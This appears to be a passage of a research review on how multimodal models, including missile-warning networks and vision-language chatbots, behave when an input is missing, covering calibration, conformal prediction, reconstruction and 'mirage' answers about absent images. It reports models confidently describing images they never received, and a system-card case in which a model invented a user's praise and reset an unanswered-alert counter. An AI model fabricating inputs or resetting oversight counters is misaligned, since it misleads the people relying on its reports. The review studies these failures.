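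The study did not remove either sensor completely, and its results with 70% of the radar points gone may not predict what happens when none are left. The 2022 detectors found some objects with a third of their lidar view but none without lidar. Blurring an image and deleting radar points are also hard to compare, because the two faults have no common scale of severity.

If a missile-warning network loses only a little accuracy when the radar drops out, it may be making good use of the infrared in the radar's absence, or it may have been relying on the infrared all along. The second would be a problem even when both sensors work, because dual phenomenology requires the radar to provide real confirmation. Running the network on radar alone would help distinguish the two, because a network that had learned to ignore the radar would do little better than guessing.

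### Tests with infrared

Infrared cameras appear in a separate line of research, which pairs them with ordinary cameras so that detectors can work in the dark. *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026) varied how often one of the two images was missing. Its metric, mAP@50, counts a box as correct if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area that the two cover together. One existing detector and the paper's own, FlexibleFusion, scored as follows:

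| Dataset | Detector | No images missing | One image always missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR-Aligned | Existing detector | 78.7 | 35.0 |
| FLIR-Aligned | FlexibleFusion | – | 76.0 |
| LLVIP | Existing detector | 97.5 | 51.7 |
| LLVIP | FlexibleFusion | 98.4 | 95.6 |

On FLIR-Aligned, the existing detector's score fell almost in a straight line as gaps became more common, from 78.7 with no gaps to 67.6 with 20% of inputs missing and 55.3 with 50% missing. The detector loses 44 points when the sensor is missing throughout, but a benchmark with 20% of inputs missing would show a loss of only 11. Averages over occasional gaps are therefore a poor guide to performance during an outage that lasts for a whole crisis.

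Blur did much less damage in a study of drone detection, *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026). The score that changed most fell from 88.0 to 82.7 when the infrared image was blurred, and to 87.0 when the visible one was. A blurred drone is still a bright patch in roughly the right place, so these results are weak evidence of how a model handles a dead sensor. Total loss remains a problem in this field, and *Admoab-DETR* (November 2026) describes sensor dropouts as a cause of worse results in detectors that expect complete pairs.

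None of these tests pairs infrared with radar. An infrared camera and an ordinary camera mounted side by side photograph the same scene at the same moment, so their images share much of the same information. A warning satellite and a ground radar observe different parts of a missile's flight, often minutes apart, so their data would overlap less. FlexibleFusion's losses may therefore be small largely because its two inputs are so similar.

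### Training with two inputs can make a model worse with one

A model that loses a sensor has less information, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Sui and colleagues separated this loss from the harm done by the training itself. Their tests used text and images, but the outputs were yes-or-no answers, like the warning network's "attack" or "no attack".

They combined nine model designs with three datasets, giving 27 settings. One dataset asks whether an internet meme is hateful, another whether a sentence follows from a picture, and the third contains chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. In each setting they measured three scores:

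- a model trained and tested on text and images
- a model trained and tested on text alone
- a model trained on text and images, then tested on text alone

The text-only model had the same design as the full one but received an empty placeholder instead of the image. The metric was F1, scored from 0 to 100, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

Removing the image from the fully trained model's input lowered its score by 4.74 points on average, with losses ranging from 0.08 to 20.29 points. In all 27 settings, this model then scored below the one trained without images.

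The average loss can be split into two parts using the published scores. With both inputs, the full model beat the text-only model by about 1.4 points, which is roughly what the images contributed. The remaining 3.3 points are how far the full model fell below the text-only model when it had no images. So about 70% of the average loss came from how the model had learned to use text alongside images, and about 30% came from the missing information.

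The most extreme case was a model for the sentence-and-picture task, which scored 86.6 with both inputs but 66.4 without the picture. Its text-only counterpart scored 81.9, so the full model failed to use information that was still available in the text.

The shortfall varies widely around this average. In 11 of the 27 settings, the full model fell less than one point below the text-only model, and some of those differences are smaller than the variation between repeated training runs. The sentence-and-picture task accounts for more than two-thirds of the total shortfall. It is also an odd task to attempt without the picture, since nobody can know whether a sentence describes a picture they have not seen. Text-only models do well on it partly because the wording of the sentences gives away some answers. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report that the same pattern appeared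 on further datasets without it.

### What changes inside the network

Sui and colleagues compared the weights of the fully trained and text-only models, layer by layer, to find out where the harm arises. Each layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights. Some patterns in the list produce a large output, and others produce almost none.

Each pattern corresponds to a direction in a space with one dimension for every number in the list. The few directions a layer responds to most strongly define a flat surface in this space, like a sheet of card in a room. If two versions of a layer respond most strongly to the same patterns, their surfaces line up and the angle between them is 0°. The more the patterns differ, the larger the angle.

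The largest angles were generally in the layers that mix text and image information, and in those that prepare each input for mixing. In the model that lost 20.29 points, one mixing layer had turned by about 16° from its text-only counterpart, while the final layer, which produces the answer, had turned by only 2°. Training with images had therefore mostly changed how the model combined its inputs.

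Across the 27 settings, models whose mixing layers had turned further tended to lose more performance when the image was missing. The correlation was 0.91, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Sui and colleagues calculated it after putting each family of models on a common scale. Without that adjustment, the correlations within the three larger families were still between 0.86 and 0.93.

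The correlation is strong enough to make the angle a useful warning sign, but it does not prove that the turning causes the drop in accuracy. A task that relies more on images could both turn the layers further and lead to a larger drop when the image is missing. In most of the designs, turning one layer part of the way back recovered some of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the turning is at least part of the cause. Unfamiliar input may be another part, because the text-only model was trained with the empty placeholder throughout, while the full model first received it in the test.

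The type of design does not reliably predict how much a model loses when an input is missing, either. Designs with cross-attention, in which each input influences how the network reads the other, generally lost more than those with looser connections. But cross-attention models had both the largest and smallest losses in the study. On the meme task, one lost 11.19 points and another, with more powerful encoders, lost 0.08. A buyer of a warning network therefore could not infer from a description of its architecture how it would behave when a sensor drops out.

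To repeat the comparison for missile warning, developers would have to train an infrared-only network alongside the combined one and test both on the same simulated attacks and false alarms. Without the infrared-only network, they could not tell how much of any loss in performance was avoidable. They would also need to count missed attacks and false alarms separately, because either can lower the F1 score by the same amount.

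## Does a model become less confident when it has less to go on?

A warning network that loses accuracy when the radar fails does less harm if its confidence also falls, because officers can then give its answer less weight. Its confidence should fall to match its accuracy. If the network is right 70% of the time without the radar, it should report a confidence of about 0.7, and a fall from 0.99 to only 0.95 would still mislead officers.

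### How often confidence rises instead

In 2023, Ma and colleagues reported that removing an input often made classifiers more confident. For each test case, they started with all the inputs and removed them one at a time, at random, until only one was left. After each removal, they checked whether the model's confidence had risen. They called the share of checks in which it rose the violating ranking rate.

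They applied the measure to two methods designed for incomplete data. CPM-Nets classifies from whichever inputs are present, while MIWAE first reconstructs the missing ones. They then retrained both with a penalty for rising confidence:

| Dataset | Inputs | CPM-Nets, without → with penalty | MIWAE, without → with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUANDROMD (malware) | Two types of data | 23.4% → 12.6% | 39.2% → 8.4% |
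| YaleB (faces) | Three sets of features | 39.2% → 15.1% | 20.5% → 14.5% |
| Handwritten (digits) | Six sets of features | 17.6% → 3.2% | 33.8% → 30.0% |
| CUB (birds) | Image and text | 2.8% → 2.2% | 23.2% → 20.2% |
| Animal (photographs) | Features from two image networks | 44.4% → 29.0% | 12.5% → 8.6% |

Without the penalty, the rate ranged from about 3% to 44% for CPM-Nets and from 13% to 39% for MIWAE. The rate depends on the method as much as on the data. CPM-Nets did best on the bird data and worst on the animal data, where MIWAE did best.

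A third model, MMTM, recognises rooms and other scenes from colour images and depth measurements, which makes it the closest of the three to a car with cameras and lidar. Its rates were the highest, at 58% and 57% on two datasets. But MMTM cannot run with an input missing, so Ma and colleagues added strong noise to the input instead. These figures therefore apply to a degraded input rather than a missing one, and the network may have become more confident because it treated the noise as a real observation.

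Most of the other "modalities" are not separate sensors either. The animal dataset, for example, contains two networks' descriptions of the same photograph. An infrared satellite and a radar would share much less information, so the rates in the table can't be used to predict rates for missile warning.

Ma and colleagues suspect that the rises come from models relying too heavily on one input. When they trained MMTM from different random starting points, the runs that relied more on one input had higher violation rates, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.92 on the two datasets. In the other models, the input that caused the rise differed from one test case to the next, so giving one input less weight in every case would help some cases and harm others.

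### What the penalty achieved

Ma and colleagues add their penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The largest improvement was on the malware data, where MIWAE's violation rate fell from 39.17% to 8.38%. On the digits its rate barely changed, and MMTM still broke the rule in about half of cases (47% and 53%). The models without the penalty were also trained on randomly reduced inputs, so training on such inputs cannot explain the difference.

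A model could avoid the penalty by becoming more confident when all its inputs are present, rather than less confident when some are missing. Ma and colleagues checked for this and found that confidence on complete inputs had changed by less than 0.1%. The penalty had mainly lowered confidence on the reduced inputs. They also tried a version that rewarded every fall in confidence, however large. That model reported extremely low confidence whenever an input was missing, even though models can sometimes still answer correctly without it.

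Accuracy on complete data rose by 0.5 to 4.6 percentage points, though many of these gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. With heavy noise on one input, accuracy on the birds rose from 71% to 81%. The published tables show that confidence rose less often, but they do not report calibration error with an input missing, so they do not show whether the remaining confidence matched how often the models were right.

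### A perfect model also breaks the rule

Even a perfect model can become more confident in a single case when it has less to go on, so some of the violations that Ma and colleagues counted may be correct behaviour. A small invented example shows how many of them could be.

Suppose that "attack" and "no attack" are equally likely, and that two sensors each point to the right answer 80% of the time, with independent errors. A perfect model's confidence would be:

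| Sensors available | How often | Correct confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 0.80 |
| Two, in agreement | 68% of cases | 0.94 |
| Two, in disagreement | 32% of cases | 0.50 |

When the sensors disagree, their evidence cancels out and the model's confidence is 0.50. Removing either sensor raises it to 0.80. The perfect model therefore has a violation rate of 32%, well inside the range Ma and colleagues found for real models.

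In this example, average confidence stays at 0.80 when the second sensor is added, since 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.80. But the second sensor separates the answers worth trusting from those no better than a coin toss, and dual phenomenology relies on the same benefit. The penalty would be 0.30 for every disagreement, so training would push the model to overstate its confidence when the sensors conflict or understate it when only one is available.

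Nobody knows what share of the real violations was justified. The violation rate also doesn't account for how much confidence rose, so a rise from 0.990 to 0.991 counts as much as one from 0.50 to 0.80.

A low violation rate is not reassuring either. A warning network that has learned to ignore the radar has a 0% violation rate for losing it, because its confidence stays the same when the radar fails. A network whose confidence is 0.99 with both sensors and 0.98 with one also has a 0% rate, even if it is right only 60% of the time.

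*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a fall in confidence can be a useful sign of error. The paper examines models that recognise human actions from video and from maps of the motion between frames, and compares each combined model's confidence with that of separate classifiers for each input. The combined model was less confident than at least one of these classifiers much more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right. The difference was 22% to 52% across four datasets (apparently in percentage points).

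Liu and colleagues suggest that the inputs often conflict in these cases, and a sound model would lose confidence when that happens, as in the example above. Even so, they train their model to avoid such falls in confidence, and they report that it becomes better at detecting its own errors. Some of the improvement may come from their use of deliberately scrambled combinations of the two inputs, labelled as partly unrecognisable, which teach the model directly what conflicting inputs look like.

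### Checking calibration with each sensor missing

Checking calibration separately for each set of working sensors is more informative. The warning network would need one check with both sensors, one with infrared alone and one with radar alone.

Researchers usually summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, measure the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A score of zero means average confidence matches accuracy in every group.

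A single score for all cases can hide a serious fault. Suppose that a network always reports a confidence of 0.90, and that the radar is off in 50 of every 1,000 cases:

| Radar | Cases | Correct answers | Accuracy | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 950 | 874 | 92% | 0.90 |
| Off | 50 | 26 | 52% | 0.90 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0.90 |

The model's overall calibration error is zero, although it does hardly better than chance without the radar. The outage cases are too few to affect the overall error.

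Sidheekh and colleagues ran one of the few tests that measure confidence and calibration after removing an input, using written and spoken digits. All four of their fusion methods became less confident on average with an input missing, so a rise in confidence is not the general rule. Confidence fell least in the method that used an ordinary neural network. Calibration became slightly worse for all four, so the change in confidence did not exactly match the change in accuracy.

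The neural network handled noise less well. It stayed fairly confident when both inputs were noisy, while the method that averages over missing inputs became much less confident. A designer who tests only what happens when a sensor stops sending data could therefore miss overconfidence when a sensor sends bad data.

Larger models have a similar problem. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) describes how models trained on images and text are overconfident when users give them only text. According to the paper, research on the calibration of such models has mostly assumed that both inputs are present.

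Moayedikia (2026), in *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, reviewed methods for handling missing inputs and found that none of the works covered had measured whether confidence stayed calibrated. They reported accuracy instead. The digit test did measure calibration, so the omission is not universal, but it occurs even in work that mentions calibration in its title.

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Elastic Alignment for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Missing Modalities* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates how uncertain each reconstructed input is and relies less on the more uncertain ones during training. The paper lists measures of accuracy, error size and correlation, but none of calibration.

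Part of their training could even make calibration worse. One loss term pulls the model's answer with some inputs missing towards its answer with all of them, and the answer that minimises this term averages the log odds instead of the probabilities. In the earlier warning example, the correct probability of attack after an infrared alarm with the radar off is 0.087, but this term alone would lead to 0.017. The ordinary training loss should pull the answer back towards 0.087, but only a calibration test could show how close it gets.

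*AECF* (Chlon, Chlon and Awada, 2025) extends the confidence penalty to every combination of inputs and does report calibration error, but its results are inconsistent. According to the text, removing one component of the method nearly doubles the error, but in the table, with half of the inputs missing, the error is 0.018 without that component and 0.020 with it. The paper also reports that the error for the worst combination of inputs fell by 30% to 40%, but the reference to the supporting table is broken. The method is a reasonable attempt, but these results are not good evidence that it works. It also shares the original penalty's flaw of discouraging rises in confidence that are correct.

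### Can a model tell when to pass a case to a person?

Confidence can help decide when a model should abstain, which means giving no answer and referring the case to a person. If confidence is a good guide, the model should score better on the cases it answers than it would on all of them.

Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested this on intensive-care patients. Their models predicted 25 medical conditions from health records, chest X-rays or both. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing). To measure abstention, they rejected more and more of the least confident predictions and averaged the score over all levels of rejection:

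| Model | AUROC without abstaining | AUROC with abstaining | Change | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | −0.056 | 1.42 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | −0.011 | 9.41 |
| MedFuse (both) | 0.739 | 0.705 | −0.034 | 2.08 |
| DrFuse (both) | 0.726 | 0.677 | −0.049 | 2.54 |
| MeTra (both) | 0.707 | 0.661 | −0.046 | 2.32 |
| MedFuse, rare conditions given more weight in training | 0.742 | 0.764 | +0.022 | 4.88 |

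Combining the two inputs improved the ranking of patients but produced a higher calibration error than using records alone. Abstaining lowered the score of every model except the last, so the models often kept the wrong cases.

On average, abstaining lowered the scores of all three fusion models less than that of the records-only model, but more than that of the X-ray model. MedFuse still had the highest average score of the five ordinary models after abstaining. These averages support a weaker claim than Lechuga López and colleagues' conclusion that fusion substantially degrades abstention. The results also varied widely around the averages, and some of the drop may arise because the score becomes unstable when a model has rejected so many cases that few patients with the condition are left.

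Overall calibration error did not predict which models would abstain well. The X-ray model had the largest calibration error but lost the least from abstaining. Giving extra weight to rare conditions more than doubled MedFuse's calibration error but made abstention help.

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute poor calibration to patients who have the condition. For MedFuse, the average error was 49% among these patients and 9% among those without the condition. But even a perfect model would do badly on this measure, because the measure groups patients by the true answer, which is not available to the model. In the warning example, a perfect model given an infrared alarm with the radar off answers "no attack" with 0.913 confidence. Among the alarms that were real attacks, that answer is wrong every time, although the model's probabilities are correct. Rare conditions will therefore have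 large errors on this measure whether or not the model is flawed.

The study shows that a model can rank cases better and still do poorly at flagging the ones that need a second look. It does not show how abstention works after a sensor fails, because it never removed an input. For missile warning, a rule that sends officers only the low-confidence outputs would be risky. If a network treats a dead radar as a working one that detects nothing, it outputs "no attack" with 0.9905 confidence after an infrared alarm, so officers would probably never see that output.

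### Guarantees for each set of sensors

Conformal prediction offers a more formal safeguard. It gives a set of answers instead of one answer with a confidence, and guarantees that the set contains the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The warning network could output {attack}, {no attack} or {attack, no attack}, and officers would know from the last that the network had not ruled out either answer.

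The method needs calibration cases, which are examples with known answers that the model did not train on. For each case, it calculates a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. It then finds a threshold that is at or above about 90% of these scores. If the threshold is 0.6, every answer with a probability of at least 0.4 goes into the set. An output of 0.97 for attack would give a set containing only attack, while 0.55 would give a set containing both answers, because the other answer has a probability of 0.45.

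The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, and only on average across the new cases. As with calibration, 92% success with the radar and 52% without it can average out to 90%. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (2023) found that two methods fell far short of the target when the most important input was missing, and that the shortfall grew as more inputs disappeared. Its remedy is to take the inputs missing from a new case and hide them in the calibration cases too before setting the threshold.

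Moayedikia sets a separate threshold for each combination of working inputs. With the radar off, the threshold might be 0.8 instead of 0.6. Any answer with a probability of at least 0.2 would then go into the set, so the network would output "cannot decide" more often. Moayedikia tested the method on invented data and on three public datasets of digits, sentiment and humour. The method met its target for every combination of inputs, and the gap between complete and incomplete cases was much smaller than with a single threshold.

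A system with M sensors needs 2^M − 1 thresholds, one for each combination of available sensors. That is three thresholds for two sensors and 31 for five. Moayedikia estimates that each threshold needs at least 1/α calibration cases, where α is the permitted error rate, and about 100 for a stable result. A 90% guarantee therefore needs at least 10 cases for each combination, and a 99.9% guarantee at least 1,000.

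These thresholds would still not be enough for missile warning. If attacks make up one case in a thousand, a network that always outputs {no attack} is right 99.9% of the time and meets almost any target. Designers would need a separate guarantee for real attacks under each combination of sensors, and the attack cases used for calibration would all have to come from simulations.

The guarantee also weakens if outages in a crisis differ from those in the calibration data. Moayedikia gives the guaranteed minimum as 1 − α − Δ, where 1 − α is the target and Δ measures how far the two sets of outages differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With a 90% target and a Δ of 0.3, the guarantee falls to 60%.

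Researchers disagree about how much they must assume about why data are missing. *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) proves its guarantee for each pattern of gaps only if the gaps are completely random, although the guarantee also held in simulations where they were not. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) fill the gaps in the calibration data with several plausible values and then reweight the cases. They report a guarantee that holds whatever the cause of the gaps. That would matter for a radar that an enemy had attacked, but the reweighting still needs calibration data that represent such an outage.

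*Beyond Imputation* (2026) notes that demanding a guarantee for every pattern can make the prediction sets too large to be informative. A warning network could satisfy any guarantee by always outputting {attack, no attack}, which would always contain the truth but would be useless. Testers would therefore have to report how often the network gives a single answer with each sensor missing, as well as how often its sets contain the truth.

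## Do models fill in the input that is missing?

Some models include a module that reconstructs a missing input from the remaining ones. Others behave as if the input had arrived, although nobody designed them to.

### How a reconstruction method works

Hou and colleagues, who use a learned token to mark missing data in their medical model, also propose a way of reconstructing the data. Suppose a patient has a tissue slide and a written report but no scan:

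1. An encoder turns each available input into a set of features.
2. A small network takes these features, with the token in the scan's place, and estimates the features that the scan would have had.
3. The system repeats the estimate several times, switching off random parts of the network each time. It uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty.
4. If the spread is above a threshold, or if the decision is a high-risk one such as planning surgery, the system passes the case to a second stage. The threshold is the level that only 5% of cases with complete data exceed.
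5. In the second stage, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in small steps, generates the missing scan from the available data and the first estimate.

Training also penalises estimates that fall far outside the normal range for each region of the body. Hou and colleagues intend this to stop the network from generating implausible anatomy. But a rare tumour also falls outside the normal range, so the penalty could lead the network to leave the tumour out of the estimated scan. The penalty also would not stop the network from adding a false finding that looks normal.

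Hou and colleagues are still testing the second stage and the rule that sends patients to it. Their published results measure how well the system predicts survival, not how closely a reconstruction matches a real scan, so they do not show how often the system would add a false tumour or erase a real one.

### A reconstructed radar picture adds no evidence

A generated scan may be very detailed, but it contains no information about the patient that was not already in the slide and the report. The same is true of a radar picture made from infrared data.

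Write R̂ for the reconstructed radar reading. The generator has only the infrared reading I to work from, plus perhaps some random noise. For a given infrared reading, it is therefore just as likely to produce a particular R̂ during an attack as at any other time:

P(R̂ | I, attack) = P(R̂ | I, no attack)

By Bayes' rule, the reconstruction therefore leaves the odds of an attack unchanged:

P(Y | I, R̂) = P(Y | I)

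The general principle is the data-processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about the thing the data describe. If Info(Y; X) is the mutual information between the true situation Y and some data X, then

Info(Y; R̂) ≤ Info(Y; I)

The generator has learned how the two sensors usually behave together from thousands of real pairs of infrared and radar readings. That knowledge can make the final answer more accurate, especially if the next stage works well only with complete inputs. But it gives no new information about whether tonight's plume comes from a missile.

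A reconstruction does harm when a later stage treats it as a measurement. In the earlier warning example, a real radar track multiplies the odds of an attack by 90, but a reconstructed track should leave them unchanged. If the network multiplies by 90 anyway, it counts the infrared alarm twice, once directly and once through the track computed from it, and reports a 0.895 probability of attack instead of the correct 0.087. The warning would also seem to satisfy dual phenomenology, because the infrared data and the reconstructed radar track agree.

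Whether the generator fills in a radar track depends on its training data. If attacks are as rare in training as in the example, the most likely radar reading after an infrared alarm is "no track". If half of the training cases are simulated attacks, 89% of the infrared alarms in training come with a track, and the generator will usually fill one in. Designers might well choose such a mix to give the network enough attacks to learn from. The same infrared alarm could therefore lead to false reassurance from one generator and false confirmation from another.

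### Models that describe images they never received

Vision-language models, such as those behind popular chatbots, answer written questions about images. In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford reported in *Mirage* that these models often answer even when there is no image. The team wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from medicine to geography. Each question refers to an image, such as one asking what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows. The team sent the questions to the models with no image and without mentioning that it was missing.

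A response counted as a mirage if it described the image without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image was missing. The models, which included versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions common in model evaluations raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. A harmless-looking change of wording can therefore make a model much more likely to fail silently.

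The descriptions included car number plates, expiry dates and diagnoses. To examine the diagnoses, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro about five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diseases were more common overall, including heart attacks and melanoma, which need urgent treatment. The test covered only one model, and asking for a diagnosis may itself suggest that something is wrong.

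### High scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six standard benchmarks with the images or videos removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. On the three benchmarks with published counts, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 63% to 75% of their accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro kept 47% to 55%.

Some of the remaining accuracy is due to chance. One of the six benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, and random guessing would get half of them right. A model that scores 70% with the images would score 50% by guessing, which is 71% of its original accuracy.

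Luck does not explain everything, though. The team trained a small text-only model on questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading vision-language models tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and answers must therefore reveal a lot about which answers are correct. Simulated attacks could have the same flaw. If they all began with the same number of launches, for example, a warning network could score well in tests without using the radar at all.

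Asadi and colleagues tried to fix three benchmarks by deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the images, which left only about a quarter of the questions. On the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter had kept only questions the model got wrong from the text alone, so the new score probably understates how well the model interprets the images.

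GPT-5.1 also did worse when the team told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. With this notice, it scored lower in 23 of 30 academic subjects, higher in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the notice makes the model more conservative, so it stops using subtle patterns in the questions, but they did not test this explanation directly.

Telling the model that an image is missing can still be worthwhile despite the lower accuracy here, because a guess labelled as a guess may be more useful than a slightly more accurate answer presented as if it were based on an image. The result also means that a test in which the model is told about the gap may not predict its behaviour when a sensor fails unannounced.

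### Why ordinary training permits this

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way that developers train these models. Training rewards a model for giving the right answer, whether or not it used the image. Compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images. The second has a higher training loss, and the difference is

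extra loss = Info(answer; image | question)

The extra loss from ignoring the image equals the information that the image provides about the answer once the question is known. If the answers can mostly be predicted from the questions alone, this extra loss is tiny, and training barely favours a model that uses the image.

Ordinary training data also contain no questions with absent images, so nothing in the training determines what the model should do with one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model averages over the images that would usually accompany such a question:

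P(answer | question, no image) = Σ P(answer | question, image) × P(image | question)

This is the averaging rule from earlier, with the question in place of the infrared reading. A model that followed it exactly could give a reasonable estimate. Errors arise because the model may instead use only the single most likely image, which amounts to filling in one value, and then present its answer as if it had received that image.

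The weights P(image | question) also come from the training data. People tend to collect and publish images that show something noteworthy, so the "typical" X-ray in a model's training data may show disease. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that this explains the alarming diagnoses, which is plausible, but they have not shown that models compute such an average. A radar generator trained mostly on simulated attacks would similarly be biased toward showing attacks.

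### Newer models still do it

The models in the Stanford study are now a generation old. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested more recent ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. They did not leave the image out. Instead, they replaced it with a black image, an unrelated image of the same kind or an image of a different kind. In a second test, they asked each model to classify the image before answering. The table shows how often the models accepted an invalid image:

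| Model | Answered without expressing doubt | Classified the image as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |

(The published rates are shares of all test cases, including those with the correct image. These figures are shares of the invalid images alone.)

These models could usually recognise an invalid image when asked about it, but otherwise they answered the question anyway. Asking helped weaker models less reliably. One of the 14 models tested accepted every invalid image even when asked to classify it.

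The first column probably overstates the problem, because the automated judge checked only whether a response expressed uncertainty. A model that accurately described the wrong image would still count as having produced a mirage. Ahmed and colleagues compared two judges on a set of smaller models. This kind of judge gave mirage rates of 70% to 98%, while one that also had a description of the image gave 45% to 88%.

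Refusals can depend on the question as well as the model. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) removed the images from 1,300 questions about scenes. Three open models never refused to answer. A fourth, Gemma 4 31B, refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relationships but 21 of 700 counting questions. A developer who tested Gemma only on spatial questions would wrongly conclude that it almost always refuses when an image is missing.

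*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested whether models can tell how much a missing input matters. The researchers gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, only part of the available information. Each model had to answer, say whether it had enough information and predict what it would answer with the rest. The researchers then supplied the rest to check these responses.

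One task was to identify a film's genres from its plot summary, its poster or both. For the median combination of model and missing input, restoring the input changed 70.1% of the answers. In another task, which had only 55 questions, the models answered questions about driving scenes using three of a car's six cameras. Adding the other three changed 28.7% of the answers. The median predicted rate of changed answers was no higher than 9.6% on any task.

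Some answers changed for reasons other than a failure to notice missing evidence. In a mathematical task where the text and the image contained the same information, 34.4% of answers still changed. The prompt also included a hint that it was normal to repeat an answer if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed this hint for two models, the rate of changed answers that the models predicted on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%, but they still usually underestimated the change.

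Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is less likely to hallucinate inputs than the company's earlier models. The card also describes a failure that has a parallel in missile warning. Fable 5.1 had to count consecutive alerts that no person had answered. It wrote that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Anthropic groups this with erratic behaviours that it found in fewer than 0.001% of the outputs it monitored.

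### Detecting a mirage from internal activity

A mirage can read just like a real description, so researchers have looked for signs of it inside the model. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) studied two open models to learn when a model ignores an image it has received.

They ran each question with and without its image. If the two responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the one produced with the image a mirage. If the model said it could not answer without the image, they labelled the one produced with the image genuine. They also reworded each question four times and looked for cases where one wording led to a mirage and another did not. This gave them pairs of examples with the same image and nearly the same question.

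They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the numbers inside the model. A probe that used a weighted sum of these numbers, trained on the matched pairs, identified mirages with 57% to 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the response did worse, so the probes were probably detecting more than a difference in wording.

Another probe, which used the difference between the model's internal activity with and without the image, reached 71% to 97% accuracy. But the labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, which may explain some of this accuracy. The method requires a second run of the model and access to its internal activity, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

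Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that there are two kinds of mirage, one in which the model answers from clues in the text and another in which it forms something like a false image internally. If they are right, removing clues from the training questions would prevent only the first kind. Their evidence for this is a correlation.

Miah and colleagues use a separate image-matching model to check whether the image fits the question, so their detector works even with closed models. It let through 10% of invalid images, but did no better than chance at detecting when the right chest X-ray had been swapped for a wrong one.

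If an input is completely absent, the software can detect this much more simply by checking whether a file arrived before it runs the model. Detectors are more useful when the wrong input arrives, such as another patient's scan or an old radar frame, although these cases are also the hardest for them to detect.

### Training a model to decline

In October 2026, Ahmed and colleagues published a method for training models to decline to answer a question when they don't have the right image. The first stage trains the link between the image and language parts of the model to match each question with the right image. The second stage presents each question four times, training the model to answer when it gets the right image and to decline when it gets a black image, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of a different kind.

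They tested the method on 1,000 new questions. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average results over four training runs were:

| Image shown | Result measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image of a different kind | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image | Refusal to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

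The method almost eliminated mirages for black images, but only reduced them by about a third for wrong images of the same kind. A black image is easy to recognise without reading the question, whereas another patient's chest X-ray looks much like the right one. The same pattern appeared in all 15 training runs, which covered ten models. (An automated judge produced these figures. Checks by human annotators suggest that it overestimates mirages.)

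The drawback is that the trained model refuses to answer about one in seven valid questions. The refusal rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most refusals. Adjusting how readily the model refuses after it has been trained can shift the balance between mirages and refusals. The model also refused more often as a valid image became more blurred, which is a reasonable response to a degraded input.

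How well training prevented mirages depended heavily on the examples used. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen on only valid and black images, it stopped producing mirages for black images but still produced them for 92% of wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about valid images barely helped with either. A warning network that has learned to recognise a dead radar may therefore still accept a frozen radar picture, which resembles a wrong image because it looks valid but doesn't show the current scene.

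### How far a warning network resembles a chat model

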